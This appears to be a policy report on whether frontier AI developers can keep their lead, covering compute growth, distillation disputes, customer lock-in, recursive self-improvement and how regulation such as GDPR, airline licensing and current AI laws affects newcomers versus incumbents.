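If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the leader has about 2.5 times (15^(1/3)) as much of it as a follower four months behind. To stay that close with a tenth of the leader's compute, the follower would have to use it about four times as efficiently as the leader does.

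A follower's lag can shrink without its capability getting closer to the leader's. If algorithms improved twentyfold a year instead of threefold, effective compute would grow a hundredfold a year, and the follower with a tenth of the compute would be only six months behind, because the leader would have passed its level that recently. But the follower would still have a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

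Even a constant lag becomes more expensive to maintain. Korinek and Vipra's growth rates imply that a dollar bought about a third more compute each year (4.1 / 3.09 ≈ 1.33). In the same illustration, the leader's spending must then grow by a factor of 5 / 1.33, or almost fourfold, each year. A follower that wants to stay ten months behind must increase its spending at the same rate, even though the cost of matching a fixed capability falls by about three-quarters each year.

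| What a developer pays for | This year | Next year | The year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's newest model | $1,000 million | $3,800 million | $14,200 million |
| A model ten months behind the leader | $100 million | $380 million | $1,420 million |
| A model as good as this year's follower | $100 million | $25 million | $6 million |

Today's capabilities soon become cheap enough for many companies to offer, but a company that waits two years must spend about fourteen times as much to be the same distance behind the leader.

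### Copying the leaders

A newcomer can adapt an open-weight model instead of training one from scratch, and many do. In an August 2026 report, Hugging Face counted more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Starting from an open-weight model makes it much easier to build a product, though not necessarily a frontier model.

Open-weight models are also less dependable than they look, because companies can stop publishing them. Meta gave away its Llama models through 2025, when it was trying to win users from stronger competitors, but in 2026 it did not publish the parameters of Muse Spark. OpenAI, by contrast, published two open-weight models in August 2025, though it kept its best models closed.

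Distillation lets a follower learn from a stronger model, even a closed one. The follower sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model to imitate the answers. Developers regularly do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. It is controversial when they do it with a competitor's model against the terms of service.

In January 2025, shortly after R1 appeared, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to ITPro's *What is AI distillation?*. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek was still trying to "free-ride" on American companies' work. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence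 developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*.

The American government supported the companies in September. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses those three companies, along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies say distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, and think the Chinese government probably knew. They also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure because it leaves out the true cost of the data DeepSeek obtained through distillation, as Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports.

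China's commerce ministry denied the accusation and said the United States had "extensively distilled Chinese models". That may be partly true of at least one company. Tom's Hardware cites a report that the American start-up Thinking Machines used a Moonshot model, among others, to generate early training data. But Moonshot had published that model openly, so using it wasn't equivalent to using fraudulent accounts. Computer Weekly points out that many people accuse the American companies themselves of training on other people's work without permission.

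Outsiders cannot easily tell how much distillation shortened the accused companies' lag. The accusers benefit from a large estimate, because it makes their competitors' achievements look less like their own. The amount of text was small by the standards of AI training. If each of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted contained 2,000 tokens, they would total 32 billion tokens, or 0.3 percent of a 10-trillion-token training set. Distillation is therefore unlikely to have replaced ordinary training data, but it could have made a large difference in the later stages of training, when developers teach a model to reason, write code or use tools. The agencies say that Moonshot used American models in these stages.

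Distillation probably can't explain all of the followers' efficiency either. By Epoch's speculative estimate, Grok 4 took a hundred times as much compute as the DeepSeek model that almost matched it less than five months later. Even at MIRI's sixtyfold yearly rate, five months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of only 5.5. DeepSeek may have had help from stronger models, but xAI may also have used far more compute than it needed, or Epoch's estimate may be wrong.

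American developers can make distillation harder. The measures that the agencies recommend, according to Help Net Security, include better identity checks and sending suspected copiers to a weaker model. But Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers also buy records of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts, and these purchases are much harder to stop.

Keeping the strongest models from the public is a more reliable defence, because a follower can't distil a model it can't use. The advisory says that Z.AI was learning from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of 2026. Z.AI would have found it harder to learn from Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected partners. But a company that withholds its best model also loses sales, and legitimate newcomers can't use that model in their own research. To promote competition, Korinek and Vipra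 instead recommend that leading companies share research results and give outsiders quick access to their most intelligent tools, though they recognise that this could conflict with safety.

### Keeping the customers

A newcomer with a good AI model still has to persuade customers to switch. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies this with an economic model of three companies over two periods. An incumbent sells access to an AI model, and a deployer adapts it for users, much as the coding company Cursor builds on models from several developers. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing AI model.

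The incumbent first chooses its licence fee and its openness, meaning how much useful information and how many tools it publishes. The deployer then decides how much to invest in adapting the model. As people use the product, the deployer learns to adapt this particular model more cheaply, which makes staying with the incumbent more attractive. Publishing more helps the deployer get started, but some of what the incumbent publishes also makes the entrant's model easier to adapt.

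In a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose the deployer's experience will save it $3 million if it stays with the incumbent, while the incumbent's published tools will save it $4 million if it switches. If the two models are otherwise equal, the deployer switches. The incumbent can respond in three ways, and the best one depends on how much the deployer learns from using the incumbent's model.

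- If the deployer learns little, the incumbent charges a high fee, publishes everything and accepts that it will lose the customer. Xu and colleagues call this strategy Harvest.
- If the deployer learns more, the incumbent keeps the fee high but publishes less, so that switching saves, say, only $2 million. They call this Defend.
- If the deployer learns a great deal, the incumbent lowers its fee to encourage use. The deployer's experience might then be worth $5 million, enough to keep it even if the incumbent publishes fairly freely. They call this Dominate.

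An incumbent may therefore be most open either when it has given up on keeping its customer or when it is confident of keeping it. If the law requires full openness, a popular remedy for concentration, an incumbent that would have chosen Dominate can no longer keep the deployer, so it raises its fee and takes what it can in the first period. The deployer then invests less in adapting the model. Under some conditions this loss outweighs the later benefit of easier switching, which Xu and colleagues call an openness trap. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with other models.

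Two other policies have mixed effects in the model. A merger between the incumbent and the deployer removes the fee between them, but it commits the deployer to the incumbent's model even if the entrant's would be cheaper to adapt. The merger benefits consumers when learning is strong and can hurt them when it is weak. A subsidy for using AI can help everyone, but in some cases the incumbent raises its fee by more than the subsidy.

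The entrant in the basic version already has a finished model. The results therefore concern how a newcomer wins customers, and are little help in judging whether it can afford to train a frontier model. They also depend on how far experience with one model carries over to another, which probably varies a lot between products.

Data from users could help the leader more directly by improving its AI model. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) describes how a better model can attract more users, whose feedback improves it further. In this theory, if the developer learns from the data faster than the data goes out of date, one company ends up with the whole market. But the theory also implies that a leader that stops investing soon loses its advantage, because customers compare models with the alternatives, and each improvement by a rival makes the leader's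 existing model less valuable.

Korinek and Vipra don't think user data is the main source of improvement in language models. They cite work by Joshua Gans showing that user data can even favour followers if additional data quickly becomes less useful. The turnover on OpenRouter in 2025 is more consistent with this view than with a winner-takes-all market, though lock-in may be stronger where switching is harder.

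### Would recursive self-improvement make a lead permanent?

All this assumes that people do most of the research. Korinek and Vipra worry that as AI does more of it, a company with better internal models could make faster progress on its next model and pull further ahead. This could eventually leave the company with a monopoly, as long as new improvements don't become too hard to find.

The faster capability grows, the more a given lag matters. Suppose capability doubles every T months on some measure, such as the length of tasks a model can complete. A leader that is L months ahead is then 2^(L/T) times as capable as the follower. A four-month lead makes the leader twice as capable if the doubling time is four months, but 16 times as capable if it is one month.

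This does not make the lead permanent. If the follower goes through the same acceleration four months later, it remains four months behind. Once progress slows to its old pace, the leader will again be only twice as capable. For the lead to last, the acceleration has to continue, or the leader has to use its temporary advantage to keep others from following. It could, for example, buy most of the available chips or win customers who are unlikely to leave.

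Whether the acceleration would continue is the question that Cunningham and colleagues try to answer. People use "recursive self-improvement" for anything from a small feedback effect to fully autonomous research, so they focus on what they call self-sustaining acceleration. In this situation AI capabilities improve faster and faster even though the number of researchers and chips stays the same. Their condition for it is

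r × e × c > 1.

Here r is the return to research, the percentage gain in algorithmic efficiency from one percent more research effort. The factor e is how much research effort rises as AI becomes more capable, and c is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. If the product of r, e and c is below 1, each round of improvement is smaller than the last, and the acceleration fades.

They set r at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both been growing about threefold a year. On Epoch's index, c is about 6.5, so e has to be at least 1 / 6.5, meaning that each additional point on the index must make AI research about 15 percent more productive. From reports of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The product of r, c and e is therefore roughly 0.6, below the 1 needed for self-sustaining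 acceleration, although they think it has been rising.

A different estimate of algorithmic progress can change the answer. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is one of the estimates in their review, r is about 2.1 and the required gain falls to around 7 percent, so the current 9 percent would be enough. But research inputs may be growing faster than threefold, which would reduce r and raise the required gain. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Two of the paper's contributors, writing for METR (2026), call the calculation "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

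Measures of AI's contribution to research also disagree. Technical workers in a METR survey reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic reported a figure of about four in its documentation for Claude Mythos Preview. Favaro and Clark, in an Anthropic report that Cunningham and colleagues cite, found that engineers were merging about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. More code does not necessarily mean proportionally faster progress, and the top score on Epoch's index had risen by only about 14 points a year since September 2024.

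AI progress can accelerate without giving one company a lasting lead. Ho and colleagues found in real data that the pace of progress nearly doubled around April 2024, yet late in 2025 they judged that OpenAI, Google and xAI were probably still within a few months of one another. A large acceleration should also be fairly easy to notice. In simulations, their method detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, although it raised a false alarm in 38 percent of cases where nothing had changed.

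Several bottlenecks could also slow an acceleration, and one is that AI may improve only some parts of the research process. If two necessary steps each use half of a developer's compute and AI eliminates almost all the compute needed for one of them, overall efficiency only doubles. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate how far additional research labour can replace compute, but Cunningham and colleagues consider the results inconclusive.

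A shortage of chips would make a sudden runaway lead less likely, but it wouldn't necessarily help newcomers. If every company can run thousands of AI researchers but few have enough compute to test the researchers' ideas, the companies with the most chips have the advantage. Revenue can strengthen that advantage, since better models bring in more money, which pays for more chips and then for still better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* includes this economic loop alongside the technological one, and finds that the two reinforce each other. Cunningham and colleagues think individual AI companies are already benefiting from the economic loop.

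Followers benefit from AI research tools too, as long as they can buy them or download an open-weight alternative. The leader's advantage in research therefore depends on how much better its internal models are than the ones available to everyone else. If each point on Epoch's index makes researchers 9 percent more productive, which is Cunningham and colleagues' rough figure, a company with an internal model five points ahead would have researchers about 50 percent more productive than its rivals' (1.09^5 ≈ 1.54). At the recent rate of progress, five points is a head start of a little over four months. That is useful, but probably less so than having ten times as many chips. At 15 percent per point, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the same head start would double the researchers' productivity.

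## When has regulation protected incumbents in other industries?

The leading AI companies already have an advantage in chips, money and loyal customers, and regulation could add to it. There is a longer record of this in other industries. Regulation protected established firms most completely when an agency could refuse entry to new ones. Ordinary compliance costs have also driven out small firms and discouraged new ones, but some of the measured effects faded within months. A few laws have instead made entry much easier.

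### Four ways a rule can favour established firms

The simplest way regulation can protect incumbents is by imposing a fixed cost. A rule that cost every firm $5 million a year would take 10 percent of revenue from a firm with $50 million in sales, but 0.01 percent from one with $50 billion. If both firms previously made a profit of 10 cents on each dollar of sales, the rule would eliminate the small firm's profit and reduce the large firm's by 0.1 percent.

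The rule can even raise the large firm's profit. If the small firm closes and its customers switch to the large one, the extra $50 million in sales adds $5 million in profit, enough to pay for compliance. If the same happens to a second small firm, the large firm earns more than it did before the rule. By contrast, a tax of 5 cents on every dollar of sales would take half of each firm's profit.

Licences and approvals also take time. A newcomer that spends $2 million a month while it waits a year for permission has spent $24 million before its first sale. An established firm waiting for the same permission can fund itself by selling its existing products.

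Incumbents can also help write the technical standards that newcomers have to meet. In 1980 American makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, faced a proposal to allow plastic conduit in the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt as law. The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the private association that writes the code, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the largest of these companies was not immune from antitrust liability.

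Lawmakers often exempt existing products and facilities from new rules. The US Clean Air Act set stricter emission standards for new power plants than for old ones, which gave the owners of old coal plants a reason to keep them running.

### An agency that kept newcomers out

The Civil Aeronautics Board gave existing airlines several of these advantages. From 1938 the Board and its short-lived predecessor controlled which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. The sixteen airlines that already flew the main routes received certificates automatically. A newcomer had to prove that "the public convenience and necessity" required its service, and existing airlines could object.

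The Board received 79 applications to start scheduled domestic airlines between 1950 and 1974 and granted none, according to a Senate subcommittee under Edward Kennedy. No new trunk airline (a carrier on the main routes) entered in the forty years before Congress deregulated the industry in 1978, although air travel grew enormously. Mergers reduced the original sixteen trunk airlines to about ten.

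The Board did admit local airlines after the Second World War to serve smaller towns, and it let some of them expand. It had no authority over airlines that stayed within one state, so Pacific Southwest in California and Southwest in Texas could charge far lower fares than airlines the Board regulated did over similar distances. Their success suggests that the Board's policy, and not just the cost of running an airline, had kept newcomers off the main routes.

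This policy protected the established airlines whether or not they had captured the Board, which Carpenter and Moss consider unproven.

Deregulation brought in many new airlines, and most of them failed. Four companies now carry most domestic passengers in the United States. One of them is Southwest, so deregulation did let a newcomer become one of the largest airlines, but it did not create a permanently open market.

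### What a privacy law did to small competitors

AI laws are more likely to resemble the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) than airline licensing, because most would impose duties on companies without limiting how many can enter the market. The GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018. It restricts the use of personal data, gives people rights over their data, and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's global revenue.

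*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the companies that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics and similar services. The researchers scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, through a connection that appeared to come from France. Within a week of the deadline, the average site had cut its suppliers from 14.5 to 12.4. Three-quarters of the drop came within about two days, so it is hard to attribute to anything but the law.

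The sites mostly dropped small suppliers. To measure the effect, Johnson and colleagues used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all the firms' market shares in percent:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. At the time, American regulators called a market highly concentrated if it scored above 2,500.

| Measure | Before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
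|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers per site, all services | 14.5 | −14.4% | +0.3% |
| Suppliers per site, advertising | 4.4 | −24.1% | −6.3% |
| HHI, all services | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| HHI, advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| HHI, visitor statistics | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| HHI, social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

Google and Facebook account for all of the initial increase in concentration. Among the remaining suppliers, the concentration index fell by 6 percent. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's and dropped one of them, it kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time.

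A fixed cost of compliance can't easily explain such a sudden change, because small suppliers lost customers that week but did not all go out of business. Johnson and colleagues suggest that websites may have preferred large suppliers because they offered a better product or seemed legally safer. Users' choices seem to have mattered less, since concentration rose by similar amounts at sites with and without tools for requesting consent.

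Most of the effect had gone by the end of 2018. One likely reason is weak enforcement, since European regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The recovery may also be smaller than it looks, because sites had been adding suppliers at about 6 percent a year before the law and might have had around 15 by December without it. Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected group of sites for comparison, so their estimates for the first week are much more reliable than those for the end of the year. However, the effect lasted in advertising, the service that regulators had examined most closely, which suggests that scrutiny mattered.

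*Before and after GDPR* (2021) compared the tracking software in mobile apps from before and after the law and found no visible change in how it was distributed among companies. The market was already highly concentrated, but some small tracking companies had won sizeable shares. The paper suggests they may have benefited from attracting less attention from regulators than the market leaders did.

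*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) estimates that the GDPR caused more than a third of the apps available in Google's store to leave, and that the entry of new apps then fell by 47.2 percent. The study followed 4.1 million apps from 2016 to 2019. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

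The apps that left had few users, but the new apps that never appeared might have become popular. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of successful new apps fell by more than 40 percent. That number would barely have fallen if developers could predict success, because higher costs would have stopped only the least promising apps. The missing apps therefore seem to have been almost as likely to succeed as those that appeared. Janßen and colleagues estimate that the loss of new apps would reduce the value consumers get from apps by 32 percent in the long run, before counting any benefit from better privacy.

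These estimates also lack a proper control group, because the GDPR covers any app that handles Europeans' data. New entries fell by about half in Apple's store too, so a policy change at Google is unlikely to explain the fall. But the Apple figures cover only new apps, so Google's own policies could still have caused some of the departures from its store. Entry had also started to fall before May 2018. Janßen and colleagues had expected this because developers knew the law was coming, but it makes the timing less conclusive than the sudden drop on websites.

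*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture deals in Europe with those in the United States and elsewhere. INFORMS, which published the study, reports that European ventures made 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones after the law took effect. The decline was steepest for new companies, companies that relied on data and companies that sold to consumers.

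Comparing Europe with America could exaggerate Europe's loss if some investment moved from Europe to America. If each starts with 100 deals and ten move from Europe to America, Europe has lost 10 percent of its deals but has 18 percent fewer than America.

Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that American investors pulled back from Europe and favoured ventures closer to home. They partly made up for this by investing jointly with others, especially in deals led by a European investor. A similar retreat could matter a great deal to AI newcomers because they depend heavily on investors.

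### Do small firms really pay the most?

In American data, the burden of regulation does not shrink steadily as firms grow, unlike in the example of the $5 million rule. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023) estimates how much of each firm's wage bill goes on complying with regulation, using records of the jobs people do at individual workplaces and the tasks those jobs involve. The average for 2002 to 2014 was between 1.34 and 3.33 percent, depending on how broadly compliance work was counted.

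Measured by the share of the wage bill spent on compliance, medium-sized firms bore the heaviest burden, and large firms bore a heavier one than the smallest firms. In the published version of the study, Trebbi and Zhang report that this share was about 47 percent higher at firms with around 500 employees than at the smallest firms. It was also 18 percent higher than at large firms, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. If the smallest firms spent 2 percent of their wage bill on compliance, for example, medium-sized firms would spend 2.9 percent and large firms 2.5 percent.

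The regulatory burden falls as a medium-sized firm becomes large, partly because the firm can spread fixed costs over more business. Many rules exempt small firms or impose lighter requirements on them, and regulators may also enforce the rules less strictly. A growing firm loses these advantages before it is big enough to spread the fixed costs.

The estimates leave out work by outside lawyers and accountants, but Trebbi and colleagues cite surveys in which outside advisers account for only 2.8 percent of compliance costs in finance and 8.7 percent in manufacturing. A more serious limitation is that the estimates are based on wages at existing firms, so they don't count firms that closed, or never started, because of a rule.

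### Which firms ask for regulation?

When Congress debated letting the Food and Drug Administration regulate tobacco in 2009, the market leader, Philip Morris, supported the bill, and smaller competitors such as R.J. Reynolds and Lorillard opposed it. Critics called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", after Philip Morris's best-known brand.

*Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2024) investigated whether this is a general pattern. In its economic model, a regulation raises every firm's costs but also drives out the least productive firms, leaving more customers for the rest. Large firms gain on balance if the rule mainly raises fixed costs, but no firm lobbies for a rule that raises only the cost of each unit. The model is a version of raising rivals' costs in which the rule treats all firms equally.

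To test this, they examined American lobbying reports from 1999 to 2020. Searching for words like "support" and "oppose" wasn't enough, because a company that supports a resolution against an environmental rule is opposing regulation. So they classified 3,086 reports by hand and trained a machine-learning model to classify the rest.

Larger firms were more likely to support stricter rules. In a later summary, Macedoni and Weinberger report that firms at the 75th percentile of sales were 12 percentage points more likely to support them than firms at the 25th. The relationship was stronger in concentrated industries and where compliance costs were mainly fixed. It remained after the researchers accounted for large firms' ability to shape the rules and their wish to look reliable or responsible.

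Some reports may have been misclassified. Of the hand-checked reports with a clear position, 21 percent opposed stricter rules. In the 2024 version, one of the two trained models found opposition in only 3 percent of the reports to which it assigned a position, so it may have missed many opponents. Macedoni and Weinberger (2026) reached the same conclusion from a narrower set of over 20,000 reports, and say a hand check of a separate sample found no systematic bias. Even if the 12-point difference is accurate, it describes a tendency and can't establish any particular company's motive.

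Firms with a lot of debt, or with expensive equipment that they could not easily use for something else, tended to oppose regulation. AI companies could support or oppose it. A technology company whose main asset is intellectual property can adapt fairly easily, but the leading AI developers now also depend on costly data centres. By this logic, they should be more willing to support a rule that requires safety reports than one that leaves their chips idle.

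### Rules that opened markets, and a market that closed without them

American drug regulation has both blocked and encouraged competition. From 1962, companies had to prove that a new drug worked, and generic manufacturers often had to repeat the original company's trials before they could sell a copy. The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 let generic manufacturers show instead that their copy delivered the same active ingredient to the body in the same way. In return, the original manufacturers could get longer patents to make up for time lost during testing and approval.

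Generics rose from about 19 percent of American prescriptions in 1984 to around 90 percent today. The Act contributed by removing a large fixed cost while still requiring drugs to be safe and effective. Other changes also helped, including state laws that let pharmacists substitute generics. Established manufacturers still delayed competition, in some cases by paying generic companies to stay out of the market for a time.

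Telephone regulation opened markets by giving newcomers access to equipment they could not afford to duplicate. The American Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to rent parts of their networks to competitors. The competitors' share of telephone lines rose from under 5 percent at the end of 1999 to nearly 20 percent at the end of 2004, though some of them, such as cable companies, used their own networks. Courts and the federal regulator then cut back the access rules, and many competitors lost the cheap connections they depended on. In France, similar rules helped the newcomer Free become one of the country's main internet providers.

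Web search became concentrated with little regulation specific to it. Nobody needs a licence to start a search engine, yet Google has handled roughly 90 percent of American searches for years. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had maintained its monopoly illegally, partly by paying other companies to make it the default search engine. It spent $26.3 billion on these agreements in 2021. Google also benefited from its scale and its many users' data, so removing regulation would not have made it much easier to challenge.

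### Which of these effects could carry over to AI?

Regulators protected incumbents most when they could refuse entry to newcomers, so an agency that licenses AI developers, as Altman proposed in 2023, would carry the greatest risk of doing the same. That risk would depend largely on the grounds for refusal. The Civil Aeronautics Board could reject an airline because existing ones already served the public well enough. An AI agency would be less able to protect incumbents if it could refuse a licence only when a model failed a published safety test, provided incumbents did not write the test. Delays in licensing could still hurt newcomers, especially since the best model usually stays the best for only a few weeks.

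Fixed compliance costs will probably matter less at the frontier than the comparison with revenue suggests. A newcomer with $50 million in revenue might spend $500 million of its investors' money on chips and staff. A rule that costs $5 million to comply with would add 1 percent to its spending, which is unlikely to decide whether it catches up. The same rule could ruin a company that builds small models and has no such investors. Exempting small developers would solve that problem, but American data on compliance costs suggest that the heaviest relative burden would then fall on companies that have just outgrown the exemption. In AI, these could include the challengers closest to catching up.

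Legal uncertainty could also favour the leaders. Businesses that fear liability for the AI models they use may choose a well-known supplier, as websites apparently did in May 2018. A newcomer could then lose customers even if it complied fully and cheaply. Clear rules and recognised certificates would reduce the problem, because customers could check a small developer's model without relying on its reputation.

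Exempting existing products would probably matter less than it did for power plants, because an AI model becomes outdated much faster. Exempting existing companies would be more dangerous, because it could protect them for as long as the airlines' original certificates did.

The Hatch-Waxman approach is harder to apply to AI because new models, unlike generic drugs, usually aren't copies of existing products. A safety test of one company's model provides little evidence about a model trained by another. But a developer that adapts an open-weight model could reuse some of the original developer's safety evidence and test only what it changed. Regulators could also publish the tests, so that newcomers would pay to run them but wouldn't have to develop their own.

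## Which AI laws would burden a newcomer more than a leader?

American laws on frontier AI mostly spare small companies, because the heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act has no such exception, so a newcomer that trains a very large model has much the same duties as Google. The American approach makes entry easier, but a newcomer's model can be largely exempt even if it is as capable as one that a leader had to assess a few months earlier.

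### The laws and the bills

| Law or proposal | Who has duties | Main duties | Strongest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 FLOP | All: technical documents, copyright policy, summary of training data. Systemic risk: testing, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
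| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | All: transparency and incident reports. Large: published safety framework and risk assessments | $1 million per violation, for large developers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, with the fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations | January 2027 |
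| California SB 813, as introduced in 2025 | Developers that choose to take part | Certification by a private body, in return for some protection from lawsuits | Loss of certification | Proposal |
| Great American AI Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP and $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, incident reports, two audits a year | $1 million a day | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers above 10^26 FLOP, in three tiers | All: transparency and incident reports. Higher tiers: safety framework, audits | Emergency shutdown | Bill in Congress |
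| Anthropic's framework | Developers above 10^25 FLOP that also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research | Testing, risk reports every six months, outside evaluation, security | Fines tied to global revenue, bans on deployment | Proposal, June 2026 |

Illinois has also enacted AI safeguards, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Technology groups complain that differing state rules raise the cost of compliance. For example, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* contrasts New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents with California's and the EU's deadlines, which depend on how serious the incident is. A single national standard would help newcomers too, since they have fewer lawyers to track several sets of rules.

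Congress had passed no such standard by the start of December 2026. According to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*, the Great American AI Act is a 269-page discussion draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that, unlike the state laws, the draft sets a revenue threshold even for ordinary "frontier developers". The same two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act in the summer. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but it was still unclear what they would do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues,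 2026).

### The same rules applied to four developers

This section uses four developers as examples. The first is a start-up that fine-tunes an open-weight model, training it a little further for its own purpose. The second is a well-funded laboratory that spends $2 billion a year on research and trains models with more than 10^26 FLOP, but has only $20 million in revenue. The third is a foreign company that trains a model of similar size and publishes the model's parameters. The fourth is Google.

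| Law or proposal | Fine-tuning start-up | Laboratory with little revenue | Foreign open-weight developer | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Usually none | Full duties | Full duties if it offers the model in the EU | Full duties |
| SB 53 | None | Lighter duties | Depends on revenue | Full duties |
| RAISE Act | None | Outside the large-developer tier | Depends on revenue | Full duties |
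| Great American AI Act | None | None | Depends on revenue | Full duties |
| FRONTIER Act | None | Lighter duties | Depends on revenue and spending | Heaviest tier |
| Anthropic's framework | None | Full duties | Depends on revenue and spending | Full duties |

SB 813 is missing from this table because certification under it would be voluntary. The bill could still favour large companies, since certification would cost money and a certified developer would be harder to sue.

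A start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model avoids the duties of a frontier developer almost everywhere. California's definition of a frontier model, which Counsel Stack reproduces, counts the compute used in the original training and in any later fine-tuning. But a company is a "frontier developer" only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the law's threshold. The natural reading is that a start-up does not become one by adding a small amount of training to someone else's model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines make a company responsible as a developer if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, which is far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses.

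The laws differ most in how they treat a laboratory with little revenue. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, criticises the earlier Great American AI Act because such a laboratory could train frontier models without any obligations under it. The FRONTIER Act would at least require the laboratory to publish transparency reports and report incidents. Once it had $50 million in revenue and had spent $1 billion on AI development over three years, it would move up a tier and need a safety framework and an annual audit. The top tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, and contains roughly five companies.

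The foreign developer's legal duties may be hard to enforce. California can sue a company in Beijing, but collecting a fine is difficult if the company has no American office or assets. The EU can restrict the sale of a model, although people who have already downloaded it can keep using it. A strict law could therefore put a domestic open-weight developer at a disadvantage against a foreign one, even if its terms were the same for both.

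Openness can also matter more than size when a law applies to models already in use. Anthropic's framework would let an agency require a developer to restrict access to such a model. Google can do this with a closed model, but an open-weight developer of any size cannot restrict access to weights it has already released.

### What compliance costs beside a training run

In a 2021 study for the European Commission, Renda and colleagues estimated the cost of the quality-management system that the AI Act would require for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A company without such a system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and €71,400 a year to maintain it. That is a serious expense for a small software company, but the estimate doesn't cover the testing and security that the Act requires of frontier developers.

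The cost of training is easier to work out. Nvidia's H100, a widely used training chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second at its rated peak. If it achieves 40 percent of that, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million chip-hours, which cost about $14 million at $2 an hour.

Suppose, for illustration, that frontier duties require 20 specialists at $500,000 each and $5 million for outside evaluators, or $15 million a year in total. At that cost, it matters a great deal where the law sets the threshold for these duties.

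| Training compute | Cost of the run | Compliance as a share of that cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | $14 million | 108% |
| 10^26 FLOP | $139 million | 11% |
| 10^27 FLOP | $1,390 million | 1% |

If the final run uses only a tenth of research compute, as it did at OpenAI in 2024 by one estimate, the shares fall to about 11, 1 and 0.1 percent. A company training at 10^27 FLOP would hardly notice the expense, while one training at 10^25 might delay a model or hire fewer researchers.

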